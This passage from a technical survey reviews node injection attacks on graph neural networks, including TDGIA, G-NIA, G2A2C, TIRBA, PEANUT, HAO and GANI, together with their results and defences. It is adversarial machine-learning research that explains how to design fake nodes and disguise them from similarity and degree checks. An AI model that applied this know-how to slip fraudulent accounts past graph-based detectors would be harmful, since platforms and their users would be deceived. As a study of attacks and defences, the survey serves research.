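where $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate now gives to the label it predicted for v before the attack. A batch has 8,800 edges, which go to the 8,800 targets with the highest scores. The competition also allowed edges between fake papers, but TDGIA uses none.

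When one batch has pushed $p_v$ close to zero, the target's score falls by about a third, so later batches are more likely to choose other targets. The effect is mild, since a target with two edges and $p_v$ near zero still scores 0.079, compared with 0.073 for a target with four edges that the surrogate classifies with certainty.

The attack then optimises the features of the new batch to lower $p_v$ across all the targets. The standard approach is to minimise $\ln p_v$. Zou and colleagues instead minimise

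$$\mathcal L_v=\max(4+\ln p_v,\,0)^2.$$

The TDGIA paper justifies this smooth loss by the slope of $\ln p_v$, which is $1/p_v$ and grows without limit as $p_v$ approaches zero. But $p_v$ comes from a softmax, so the slope of $\ln p_v$ with respect to the network's final score for the label is only $1-p_v$. The smooth loss probably helps mainly by changing which targets the optimiser works on.

| $p_v$ | Slope with $\ln p_v$ | Slope with the smooth loss |
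|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

The standard loss gives the largest gradients to targets whose predictions have already changed. The smooth loss is zero for any target whose correct-class probability is below $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, so only the remaining targets affect the optimisation.

A sine function keeps every injected feature between −1 and 1. Clipping larger values instead would leave them stuck at the limit, because the gradient there is zero. Genuine features range from −1.74 to 1.63, so the injected ones lie within the normal range, although they can exceed the cut-off of 0.4 that some defences used.

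Each batch takes 2,000 rounds of optimisation, for a total of 10,000. Zou and colleagues trained the surrogate for the same number of rounds, so the attack is practical on a large graph. They left NIPA out of the comparison because it could not handle graphs of this size.

### Results against the twelve best defences

The main measure is a weighted average of accuracy over the competition's twelve best defences. The defence that does best against a given attack gets 24% of the weight, the top three together get 54% and the worst gets 1%. An attacker therefore gains little by defeating only the weak models. One entry cut the plain average to 60.02%, further than the best entry did, but left the weighted average at 66.29%.

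| Attack | Plain average (%) | Weighted average (%) | Weighted loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.54 | 68.57 | |
| Best competition entry | 61.18 | 64.87 | 3.70 |
| Random edges, standard loss | 59.80 | 65.04 | 3.53 |
| AFGSM, adapted to evasion | 59.22 | 64.74 | 3.83 |
| TDGIA | 55.00 | 60.49 | 8.08 |

Random edges with optimised features did almost as much damage as the best entry, so the entrants' choice of edges seems to have helped them little. TDGIA's choice of edges mattered much more, since the drop in weighted accuracy shrank by almost half when Zou and colleagues replaced its edge rule with random or evenly spread edges. The smooth loss function contributed less, raising the damage from 3.53 to 4.14 points for the random-edge attack and from 3.83 to 4.09 for AFGSM.

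Most of TDGIA's advantage therefore comes from targeting papers with few links. The averages don't separate damage to these papers from damage to well-connected ones, which may have been much safer.

Zou and colleagues also tested TDGIA on ogbn-arxiv, a standard citation graph, and on a graph of Reddit posts. The budget for each graph was again 500 added nodes with at most 100 edges per node, and the target models were seven widely used ones. The accuracies below are weighted averages.

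| Graph | Nodes | Average degree | No attack (%) | AFGSM (%) | TDGIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 13.7 | 71.34 | 66.96 | 58.53 |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 99.6 | 95.62 | 93.61 | 88.14 |

A fake node with 100 edges is conspicuous on ogbn-arxiv but ordinary on Reddit. A degree budget is therefore a poor measure of stealth unless it is compared with the graph's average degree. The smaller loss on Reddit fits the λ rule, since most Reddit posts have many genuine neighbours, but other differences between the two graphs could also explain it.

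Accuracy also depended heavily on the node budget. Adding 2,000 fake papers, about 4% of the number of targets, reduced the accuracy of several models on the citation graphs to below 10%.

### Transfer from the surrogate

TDGIA optimises its fake papers against the surrogate and never queries the real defences, so its results depend on whether features that mislead the surrogate also mislead other networks. Of the seven surrogates tested, the GCN worked best, with a loss of 8.08 points. GraphSAGE worked worst, with a loss of 4.87, which was still more than the best competition entry achieved. Zou and colleagues suggest that GCN attacks transfer well because most other graph networks derive from the GCN.

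Several features of the experiment made transfer easier. The attacker had the same graph and training labels as the defenders. On ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, one of the seven victims was a GCN of the same design as the surrogate, trained from a different random start. Zou and colleagues also identified the best surrogate by testing the attacks on the defences, which a real attacker may be unable to do. The results are good evidence that hiding a model's weights gives little protection when its training data is public, but weaker evidence about a platform that also hides its graph.

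### Why an undefended network is a poor test

Most of the leading attacks cut the accuracy of a plain GCN from 68.37% to below 35%. Against the twelve defences, the same attacks rarely cut the weighted average accuracy by more than 4 points. NIPA's results all come from a plain GCN, so they may overstate its effect on defended models.

Zou and colleagues report that simply adding layer normalisation, which rescales each node's internal representation to a standard range, makes a GCN much more robust. Their surrogate model also used it, so they developed TDGIA against a fairly strong model.

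*Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense* (2020), a paper by competition entrants, reports a similar gap. Their attack cut the accuracy of their own two-layer GCN from 60% to 30%, but their defence kept 89% of its predictions unchanged under the same attack. They had selected that defence partly for its robustness to their own attack, so the 89% is weak evidence of how it would perform against other attacks.

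Ngo and colleagues found the gap again in 2026, in a study of edge-editing attacks with more than 453,000 experiments. On Cora, six established evasion attacks that could change a single edge misled a plain GCN on 26% to 32% of targets. They succeeded on only 7% to 8% against GNNGuard, a defence that reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbours. A simple baseline that chose edges using degrees and features, without a surrogate model, reached 13% against the GCN and 6% against GNNGuard. The established attacks' large advantage over the baseline thus nearly disappeared when the network was defended.

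### Results since 2021

TDGIA is no longer the strongest injection attack. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) compared it with a newer attack, QUAGIA, on three defended models, using a score that falls as the damage increases. At the largest budget on Cora, the average score was 0.984 under TDGIA and 0.818 under QUAGIA. Adding a term that makes fake nodes resemble their neighbours lowered TDGIA's score to 0.909. QUAGIA can query the model it attacks, so it has information that TDGIA lacks.

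Later attacks drop some of TDGIA's other assumptions. *PEANUT* (2026) presents an injection attack that needs no surrogate. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* describes a method in which the choices of features and edges inform each other, whereas TDGIA fixes each batch's edges before choosing the features.

Researchers still use TDGIA to test defences. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) covers several kinds of attack in its evaluation, and TDGIA is the only node injection attack among them. That paper describes the fake nodes as labelled, although the original attack adds them after training, when labels would have no effect. Given the QUAGIA results, a defence that withstands only TDGIA has passed a fairly easy test.

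*ZeroGAR* (2026) extends the tests to zero-shot models, which classify nodes in a new graph without training on its labels. Under the largest injection attack on Cora, the accuracy of one such model, OFA, fell only from about 26% to 25%, but OFA was so inaccurate before the attack that the small drop is little evidence of robustness. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, OFA lost more than a fifth of its accuracy, and on an Instagram graph its accuracy rose from about 49% to 54%.

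## G-NIA and later black-box attacks: one added node and very few edges

TDGIA used 500 fake papers because it attacked 50,000 targets at once. An attacker with a single target, such as one fraudulent account that has to pass as legitimate, can succeed with far fewer injected nodes. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the smallest possible budget, one injected node with one edge (ρ = 1, τ = 1). The attack succeeded on almost every target in two of their three graphs. They argue that one new follower on a social network is much harder to notice than many new followers at once. The injected node needs no label because this is an evasion attack.

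### How G-NIA builds the node

Tao and colleagues first optimised the node's features and edge from scratch for every target. This worked well but took 1.17 seconds per target. They then trained a generator, the generalizable node injection attack (G-NIA), which produces a node for a new target in about 0.0025 seconds. It works in two steps:

1. A small neural network chooses the features. Its inputs are the target's internal representation in a surrogate model and the surrogate's weights for two classes, the true one and the likeliest wrong one. Continuous features stay within the range of the real data. Where features are yes-or-no words, the network selects a limited number of them.
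2. A second network scores the target and each of its direct neighbours as possible partners. The new node's features are among its inputs, so the choice of edge depends on them. The node links to the highest scorers, up to τ.

Both networks train together to minimise

$$Z'_{t,y_t}-\max_{k\neq y_t}Z'_{t,k},$$

where $Z'_{t,k}$ is the probability that the surrogate gives class k for target t after the injection, and $y_t$ is the true class. A negative value means that the attack has succeeded. When Tao and colleagues hid the features from the second network, the success rate on Reddit fell from 99.9% to 62%. Replacing the generated features with those of a random real node did even more harm to the attack.

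The generator was trained on 80% of the nodes and attacked the other 20%. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified when the attack added one node and one edge per target.

| Graph | No attack | NIPA | AFGSM | G-NIA | Separate optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (sample) | 8.15 | 10.54 | 68.57 | 99.90 | 100 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | 21.01 | 22.20 | 85.76 | 98.76 | 98.60 |
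| Citeseer | 22.04 | 22.99 | 84.60 | 85.55 | 86.97 |

On Citeseer, where each feature records whether a word is present, G-NIA beat the older AFGSM by less than one point. It had a large lead on Reddit and on ogbn-products, which links Amazon products that customers buy together. That lead is partly because these two graphs have continuous features, while AFGSM was designed for binary ones.

Tao and colleagues also tested generators trained on a GCN against other networks. Against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, G-NIA still succeeded on 94.6% of Reddit targets and 95.0% of ogbn-products targets. On Citeseer the GAT misclassified only 36.5% of targets, compared with 21.1% when there was no attack. Another test used one injected node to attack three nearby targets at once, with a larger edge budget. The GCN then misclassified 92.6% of targets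 on Reddit and 63.5% on Citeseer.

Tao and colleagues wrote their own version of NIPA and report that it reproduced the original poisoning results when the fake nodes kept their fractional, noisy features. When those features were rounded to binary values, like those of real papers, the attack had little effect on Citeseer. They conclude that NIPA's published strength came from the unnatural features, and their replication supports the suspicion that noise accounted for some of the damage reported in 2019.

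### Why one edge can be enough

The attacker controls everything the injected node sends along its edge. In a simple example with a single GCN layer, the target and all its genuine neighbours have a value of 1 for the correct class, and each neighbour has as many links as the target. The injected node has one edge and supports only a rival class. The prediction flips once the injected node's value for that class exceeds the following thresholds.

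| Genuine neighbours of the target | GCN | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 11 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 101 |

Targets with few neighbours are easiest to flip, which is why TDGIA's scoring rule puts them first. In a GCN, the threshold grows only with the square root of the number of neighbours, so even a well-connected target can be flipped if the injected features can be large. The one-edge limit hardly hinders the attacker here, because the injected node's message to the target would be 42% weaker with five edges than with one.

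A value of 14 is possible even when a rule caps each feature at the largest genuine value, because a Reddit post in these tests has 602 features and the attacker can set every one to whichever end of the range favours the rival class. A genuine post has a mix of high and low values that point towards several classes. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* states the usual limit as a single minimum and maximum shared by all features, so a feature that is always close to zero in real data can take the largest value found anywhere in the graph.

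Tighter limits reduce the damage. In the separate optimisation on Citeseer, 94.98% of attacks succeeded when Tao and colleagues let the fake paper contain as many words as the longest real one, and 86.97% succeeded when they allowed only the average number. They also plot four of G-NIA's nodes among genuine nodes in two dimensions as evidence that the injected nodes blend in. This is weak evidence, because a projection from 602 dimensions to two can hide large differences. When a language model computes the features from text, as in the setting of Ma and colleagues, an attacker can't set the features directly and has to supply text that produces them.

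The test graphs also had unusually few edges. Tao and colleagues drew 12,000 Reddit posts at random and kept the largest connected part, for which they report an average degree of 3.7, compared with 99.6 in the full graph. Sampling one post in twenty removes about 95% of each post's neighbours, and so most of the genuine messages that would dilute one from an injected node. The 99.9% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the full graph.

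### GA2C and G2A2C: learning from queries

G-NIA needs a surrogate model, which may differ from the real one. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) removes this need. The attacker sees the graph and all node features and can query the victim model, but has no access to its weights or gradients. The attack, GA2C, makes each injection through a sequence of decisions, first generating the node's features from the target's neighbourhood and then adding edges one at a time.

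After adding each edge, the attacker queries the model and computes a reward. The reward is the increase in the model's loss on the target, measured against the model's original prediction, plus a bonus if the prediction changes. The attacker needs the model's probabilities as well as its final label to compute this, but doesn't need the true label. A separate network estimates the expected reward, and training makes an action more likely if it earned a higher reward than this estimate.

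GA2C and NIPA both use reinforcement learning, but NIPA's method scores every option before choosing one. That would be infeasible for features, since there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 words from 1,000. GA2C instead learns a probability for each word and samples words using those probabilities.

The fine-grained reward also matters. When Ju and colleagues rewarded only changes in accuracy, the attack with three nodes per target left the GCN's accuracy on Cora at 71.3%, compared with 57.1% for the full method. This suggests that NIPA's crude reward of +1 or −1 weakened its attack.

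GA2C gave each injected node as many edges as an average real node. With one such node per target, GCN accuracy fell from 81.5% to 70.8% on Cora, from 70.3% to 62.6% on Citeseer and from 79.0% to 61.3% on Pubmed. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presented a later version, G2A2C, which handles continuous features and needs only one edge. The table shows misclassification rates in percent at ρ = 1 and τ = 1.

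| Graph | Features | Edges ÷ nodes | No attack | G2A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | yes-or-no | 2.0 | 18.4 | 36.3 |
| Citeseer | yes-or-no | 1.4 | 21.1 | 49.4 |
| Amazon Photo | yes-or-no | 15.6 | 17.8 | 33.6 |
| Amazon Computers | yes-or-no | 17.9 | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| Pubmed | continuous | 2.2 | 21.9 | 74.1 |
| Reddit (sample) | continuous | 3.7 | 8.5 | 98.7 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | continuous | 7.4 | 24.3 | 97.4 |
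| Wiki-CS | continuous | 18.5 | 21.3 | 86.6 |

The type of feature matters more here than the number of neighbours. Wiki-CS, which has continuous features, is about as dense as Amazon Computers, which has binary ones, but the attack added 65 points of error on the first and only 18 on the second. Error rose by at least 52 points on graphs with continuous features (on Pubmed) and by at most 28 on graphs with binary features (on Citeseer). The graphs differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A term in G2A2C's training objective penalises features that stray from the real distribution, which discourages unusual nodes but doesn't forbid them.

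Ju and colleagues report that G2A2C beat G-NIA and TDGIA on all eight graphs, but part of this comparison is doubtful. They describe the victim as a GCN, yet their figures for G-NIA on Reddit, ogbn-products and Citeseer match, after rounding, those Tao and colleagues had published for the transfer attack on a GAT. The error rates without an attack also match. When Tao and colleagues attacked a GCN using a surrogate of the same type, G-NIA did better on all three graphs than G2A2C did in the later paper, though they used a smaller version of Citeseer.

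### The attack of July 2026

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* introduces TIRBA, which keeps G2A2C's reward and training method but adds guidance for the new node's features. The attacker picks the model's second most probable class for the target, averages the features of accessible nodes that the model assigns to that class, and steers the new node's features towards this average. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than any other change.

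With one node and one edge, TIRBA raised a GCN's error rate from 19.8% to 63.8% on Cora, from 31.6% to 74.0% on Citeseer and from 23.7% to 88.8% on Pubmed. G2A2C reached 33.1%, 53.7% and 81.2%. The attacker can query prediction scores a limited number of times, but the paper doesn't state the limit, so it is unclear how many queries the attack would need against a service that restricts them.

TIRBA is said to have the advantage of coordinating features and edges, but these tests barely measure that. The first edge always goes to the target, so at τ = 1 there is no edge to choose and the attacks can differ only in their features. TIRBA samples feature values between 0 and 1, and the paper describes no rounding step, whereas G2A2C rounds its values on graphs with binary features. If TIRBA used fractional values on Cora and Citeseer, some of its lead could have the same source as NIPA's early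 results.

Pubmed also looks like an easy test. A random node with one edge raised the GCN's error rate there to 62.8%, an increase 60% as large as TIRBA's. On Cora, a random node raised the error rate by less than four points.

### PEANUT: many weak edges and no features

The attack in *PEANUT*, from March 2026, assumes that the attacker knows the graph. The attacker queries the model once for its output on every node, then computes the attack directly, without a surrogate model. The injected nodes have features of zero, so they serve only as relays between existing nodes.

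As in AFGSM, the derivation drops the GCN's non-linear step, so the output of two layers is $Z=S^2XW$, where $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. Let $S_v$ hold the weights of the edges between existing and injected nodes. The output for the existing nodes then changes by

$$Z'-Z=S_vS_v^{\top}XW.$$

The attacker gets the largest change from a fixed sum of squared edge weights, Δ², by setting $S_v=\Delta\,u_1v^{\top}$, where $u_1$ is the dominant eigenvector of $(XW)(XW)^{\top}$ and $v$ divides the weight among the injected nodes. Since the attacker can't see $W$, PEANUT substitutes the observed output $Z$ for $XW$. It also sets negative edge weights to zero, in case the model rejects them.

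This budget has no τ. The cap Δ² equals the number of ordinary edges that ρ nodes of average degree would have, but PEANUT can divide it into any number of fractional edges. The eigenvector has an entry for every existing node, and the attack picks the eigenvector's sign to keep as many positive entries as possible, so an injected node will usually link to at least half the graph. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the linear network lost on Cora, starting from 86.9%.

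| Injected nodes | TDGIA | G2A2C | Random weights | PEANUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 27 | 1.45 | 2.19 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 135 | 16.03 | 9.78 | 33.32 | 41.58 |
| 270 | 29.50 | 19.65 | 56.39 | 58.74 |

PEANUT is weak at small budgets and very strong at large ones. Random weights did almost as well, so most of the damage comes from being allowed to add fractional edges everywhere, and the eigenvector adds a smaller gain. An attacker who could write directly into the normalised matrix $S$ would cut accuracy by 59.2 points with only two nodes, but would need access to the model's internal input. A platform whose edges are either present or absent could reject fractional weights.

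A version of GraphSAGE that averages over neighbours lost only 3.1 points of accuracy to 135 injected nodes with all-zero features, but 54.5 points when those nodes had random features. A filter that deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features limited the linear network's loss to 0.4 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

PEANUT also attacks models that predict one number for a whole graph, such as a property of a molecule. This attack needs the internal node representations, which a deployed service may not expose. Five injected nodes raised the prediction error on ZINC, a collection of molecules, from 0.73 to 1.75. This is a large budget, since the molecules have 23 atoms on average. Random weights raised the error on ZINC to 1.61, and they did more damage than PEANUT on AQSOL, another collection of molecules.

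### One node per target

The success rates for G-NIA, G2A2C and TIRBA are measured over separate attacks, each with its own injected node. A rate of 99% at ρ = 1 therefore means that almost any single node is vulnerable, not that one fake account can disable the model. G-NIA's test on Reddit had about 2,000 targets, so misleading all of them at once would take about 2,000 fake accounts in a graph of 10,004 nodes. In the PEANUT experiments, where the node budget covers the whole graph instead of each target, G2A2C lowered accuracy on Cora by only 2.2 points with 27 injected nodes.

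ρ and τ also don't measure how hard it is to find the attack. In a two-layer network, the message from an injected node with one edge reaches a target only if the node links to the target or to one of the target's neighbours. For an average paper in Cora-ML, that leaves about seven choices, which an attacker or a defender could try one by one. The attacker must also choose the node's features, which neither budget limits. Two attackers with ρ = 1 and τ = 1 can therefore differ enormously in strength if one may use any feature values and the other has to copy those of a real node.

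The main tests of G-NIA, G2A2C and TIRBA all used undefended networks, and Tao and colleagues left robust models to future work. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* describes G2A2C as still vulnerable to defences that cut edges between dissimilar nodes. An attack with one edge is especially vulnerable to these defences, because removing that edge removes all of the injected node's influence. Some later certificates delete edges at random, which has the same effect if they delete that edge.

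## HAO and GANI: added nodes made to resemble the rest of the graph

The node and degree budgets limit how much an attacker can add, but not how strange the added nodes look. A fake paper with five citations satisfies τ = 5 even if its text is random words. In 2022, Chen and colleagues found that the most damaging injected nodes tend to look nothing like their neighbours, so a simple defence can disconnect them. They developed the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), an extra term for existing attacks that makes injected nodes resemble the nodes they link to. GANI, an attack from the same year, instead gives injected nodes degrees and features typical of the whole graph.

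### Why the strongest injected nodes stand out

Chen and colleagues' theorem that injection can do at least as much harm as edge editing assumes a linear network with fixed weights, a graph without isolated nodes, and budgets far smaller than the graph. It also assumes that both attackers find the best possible attack.

The proof also shows where the strange features come from. Where an edge-editing attacker would link a target u to a node v from another class, the injected node w starts, in a one-layer network, with the features

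$$x_w=\sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\;x_v,$$

where $d_v$ is v's original number of edges, including the one to itself. The injected node is a rescaled copy of v, so it has the same cosine similarity to u as v does. This measure compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors with nothing in common. The attacker's later adjustments to $x_w$ tend to make w less similar to u.

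Chen and colleagues measure the effect with node-centric homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u=\cos\Big(x_u,\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary degree. In the three-paper example, paper t has a homophily of 1 before the attack, because all three papers have the features (1, 0). Adding the fake paper with features (0, 4) lowers t's homophily to 0.33, and the fake paper's own homophily is 0. On real graphs, Chen and colleagues found that injection created a distinct group of nodes with unusually low homophily, while edge editing changed the homophily distribution only slightly.

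### Removing dissimilar neighbours

A defender can use this difference. GNNGuard compares the representations of linked nodes at each layer, ignores neighbours whose similarity is too low, and weights the others by how similar they are. Chen and colleagues built two faster defences on the same principle, EGNNGuard and a robust graph attention network (RGAT), usually with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.1. In the three-paper example, the fake paper has a similarity of 0 to t, so the defence would cut its only edge and restore the original prediction.

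This protection had little effect on clean accuracy on Cora. A plain GCN classified 84.99% of test papers correctly, compared with 83.58% for GNNGuard, 84.45% for EGNNGuard and 85.75% for RGAT. In the experiments, injection did more damage than edge editing to undefended models, but less to models with these defences.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under pruning, injection is no more harmful than edge editing, but the experiments are better evidence for the reversal. The proof assumes that a node's features reveal its class exactly, so every pair of nodes from different classes has the same low similarity. A defence that cuts edges at or below the lowest similarity in the original graph would then also cut the cross-class edges that an edge-editing attacker adds. The proof also sets aside injected nodes that stay above the threshold, because it assumes the attacker would keep optimising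 and push the similarity lower, but an attacker who knows about the defence can stop earlier.

### How HAO changes the attack

HAO gives the attacker a reason to stop. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f(G')\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}h_w,$$

where $N$ is the set of injected nodes and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ falls as the network makes more mistakes. The second term rewards injected nodes that resemble their neighbours, and λ sets the size of the reward. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary attack.

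Chen and colleagues would ideally set a firm limit on how far the graph's homophily distribution may shift. They found this hard to enforce, because cutting every edge that violates the limit would leave no edges in an attack designed without regard to it. HAO is a softer substitute that doesn't guarantee the shift stays below any particular value.

In the three-paper example, paper t changes class whenever the fake paper's physics value exceeds its biology value by more than about 3.33. Features of (0.38, 3.72) achieve this with a similarity to t of just over 0.1, so a defence that compares the original features using a threshold of 0.1 would keep the edge. Passing a threshold of 0.5 would require much larger features, such as (4.6, 7.95). If every value is capped at 4, no single fake paper can flip t with a similarity above about 0.16. Similarity checks are therefore much more effective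 when the defender also limits the size of the features.

This also affects a small guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for pruning defences. It covers one injected node linked directly to a target in a linear network, again with idealised features. The node can change the prediction only if its similarity to the target falls below a bound. The bound is lower, and the attack easier to detect, if the target has many neighbours or high homophily. But the bound also depends on how large the injected features can be, as the example shows.

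### Accuracy with and without HAO

Chen and colleagues allowed 60 injected nodes on Cora, with up to 20 edges each. They generated the attacks on a GCN surrogate and applied them after training. The table shows accuracy in percent for two ways of choosing the edges, both with optimised features.

| Model | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA + HAO | Random edges | Random edges + HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
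| GNNGuard | 83.6 | 83.4 | 50.8 | 83.1 | 44.0 |
| RGAT | 85.7 | 81.8 | 57.0 | 79.3 | 52.6 |
| EGNNGuard with extra defences | 83.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 78.0 |
| RobustGCN | 84.6 | 71.3 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| GCN with layer normalisation | 84.5 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 58.5 | 58.8 |

Only the first three models compare neighbours. TDGIA alone barely lowers GNNGuard's accuracy, but adding HAO brings it below 61.75%, the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Against the last two models, HAO makes little difference and weakens TDGIA by about two points. TDGIA's edge rule was very important on the competition graph, but here random edges did more damage in nine of the table's ten comparisons.

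HAO mainly helps attacks get past defences that check similarity. It weakens attacks on a plain GCN, and weakens them more as λ increases. Chen and colleagues show this in plots and give one average for the plain GCN across all their attacks, 36.62%. Averaged over all the models they tested, HAO lowered accuracy under TDGIA by only 1.6 points, from 66.86% to 65.22%.

Even there, HAO doesn't always succeed. The EGNNGuard version in the table adds layer normalisation and adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered features, and it kept about 78% accuracy under both HAO attacks. Lai, Zhu and colleagues later used HAO to test their smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the graph.

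The injected nodes in the Cora test still stand out by their degree. An average paper has 3.84 edges, so a fake paper with 20 has about five times as many, and together the fake papers add 23% to the number of edges. A degree filter might catch fake papers that the similarity check misses.

On Reddit, Chen and colleagues allowed 300 injected nodes with up to 100 edges each. A degree filter would not have helped, because 100 edges is an ordinary number in that graph. Against one attack on 800 selected posts, the best plain similarity defence had 92.4% accuracy when the attack did not use HAO and 46.8% when it did. The best model with extra defences still reached 90.8%.

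### GANI: ordinary degrees and typical features

*GANI* criticises HAO for preserving similarity between neighbours while ignoring the degree distribution. It also objects to giving every injected node the same degree, since a large group of new nodes with identical degrees would be easy to find. That degree is usually the graph's average, which NIPA also uses to set its edge budget.

GANI is a poisoning attack that tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It adds nodes one at a time in three steps:

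1. It picks a random original node and copies its degree, up to a maximum of twice the graph's average. On the version of Cora in these tests, the maximum is about eight edges.
2. It assigns the new node a random class and gives it the features that occur most often in that class. The number of features matches that of an average node, and each value is the average among nodes of the class that have the feature.
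3. It chooses neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 40 candidate sets, recombines them and makes random changes, for up to 100 rounds.

The algorithm ranks the sets by how many test nodes a linear surrogate model misclassifies. Many sets tie, because a few edges rarely change many predictions. GANI breaks ties in favour of the sets that most reduce the share of each target's neighbours with the target's own label. HAO thus raises homophily, defined as the similarity of features around the injected nodes, while GANI lowers it, defined as the agreement of labels around the targets.

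The main tests added 5% more nodes, then retrained each victim model on the altered graph. Jaccard is a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes before training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, GANI | Jaccard, no attack | Jaccard, GANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.60 | 77.25 | 83.55 | 78.35 |
| Citeseer | 72.87 | 70.27 | 72.94 | 70.53 |
| Cora-ML | 85.36 | 80.82 | 85.39 | 80.94 |
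| Pubmed | 86.49 | 83.92 | 86.52 | 84.06 |

Removing dissimilar neighbours barely helped. One likely reason is that a fake paper made of a class's most common words shares words with many genuine papers.

The damage is modest, however. NIPA did more harm on the same Cora-ML graph with only 1% more nodes, though it also used fake labels and noisy features. GANI beat the other attacks in its own tests. The best of the others left the GCN at 81.00% accuracy on Cora, but most of them were designed for other settings and had to be adapted for the test.

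Most of GANI's effect comes from its choice of neighbours, while its features serve mainly to make the added nodes resemble the existing ones. Accuracy on Cora fell to 79.46% with random features and chosen neighbours, but was still 83.00% with GANI's features and random neighbours.

### Nodes that look too normal

*GANI* tests whether DOMINANT can find the injected nodes. DOMINANT is a detector that learns to reconstruct the graph and flags the nodes it reconstructs worst. When it flagged as many nodes as the attacker had added, none of them was an injected node. This is stronger evidence of stealth than a plot in which the injected nodes appear to blend in.

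The AUC from the same test is less reassuring. It is the probability that the detector gives a random injected node a higher anomaly score than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. DOMINANT scored 0.49 on Cora-ML, but only 0.32 on Cora and 0.20 on Pubmed. On Pubmed, the injected nodes looked more normal than most genuine ones, so a defender who reversed the ranking and flagged the most normal-looking nodes first would have had an AUC of 0.80.

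An even simpler check is to search for duplicates, which could find the injected nodes without a neural network because all those assigned the same class have identical features. Adding 5% more nodes to Cora means about 124 fake papers in seven classes, or roughly 18 with identical features per class. *GANI* suggests adding some randomness to the features, which would defeat a search for exact duplicates, but the reported results are for the version without it.

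### Real users in graph transformers

An attacker can avoid inventing features by injecting nodes that belong to real users, as Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) did in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*. A graph transformer uses attention to let each node draw on every other node, not only its neighbours, so limits on how far a message spreads through a k-layer network don't apply to it.

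The model classified news stories as fake or real using the tree of accounts that retweeted each story. The attacker took users from other trees and attached them as new retweeters with their features unchanged, which Foth and colleagues describe as impersonating an existing user. The attacker knew the model's weights and attacked after training. The budget was a share of the tree's edges. There was no separate degree budget, but the result had to remain a tree.

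At a budget of 10%, the accuracy of Graphormer, a transformer, fell from 98% to 38% on celebrity news and from 92% to about 67% on political news. The average celebrity tree has 58 nodes, so this budget allows about five new edges. Another transformer, SAN, lost at most 11 percentage points on either collection. These figures are fairly rough because each comes from 50 test graphs.

Foth and colleagues then measured node-centric homophily, as defined by Chen and colleagues. It hardly fell, even when the budget was 25% of the edges, and for several models it rose on the celebrity news data. No altered tree had lower homophily than the lowest already found in the training data. They conclude from these measurements, not from a test of the defence, that removing nodes with unusually low homophily would not stop the attack. Adversarial training did help, and made Graphormer much more robust.

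The experiment shows that injection can be very harmful without lowering homophily. It doesn't refute the earlier finding about citation networks, where the attacker optimised the features freely. The task is also different, because the model here classifies a whole tree, which is small enough that a few injected nodes can make up a large part of it.

### What a degree cap can and cannot do

A degree cap doesn't restrict the features of injected nodes, so it allows both obvious fakes and well-disguised ones. Budgets based on connections are still common. *PEANUT* uses one, though its injected nodes have all-zero features and would be easy to spot in most graphs.

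Measures of similarity have a different weakness, because an attacker can optimise against them. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested existing measures with attacks that deliberately lower the score. It found the measures "readily bypassable", as the score fell sharply while the attack stayed about as harmful. It argues that a good measure should let an attacker lower the score only by doing less damage. Node-centric homophily only partly met this standard on Cora, where HAO reduced TDGIA's damage by about two points against some models.

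Attackers have also found better ways to disguise added nodes. The attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* starts with the victim's features and changes them only within a fixed range, so the new node stays similar to the victim. In *JANUS*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks relied on indirect measures of stealth or copied only local structure. Their attack also tries to match patterns across the whole graph. A defender who checks only degrees, or only similarity between neighbours, could miss these nodes.

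The degree cap is more useful for a certificate than a similarity check. A platform can enforce the cap by refusing any connection beyond it, without deciding what a normal account looks like. A proof that allows any features within the cap would cover HAO, GANI and future disguises. A proof could instead cover only nodes that pass a similarity check, but the platform would then have to apply exactly that check to every new node and turn away genuine users who fail it.

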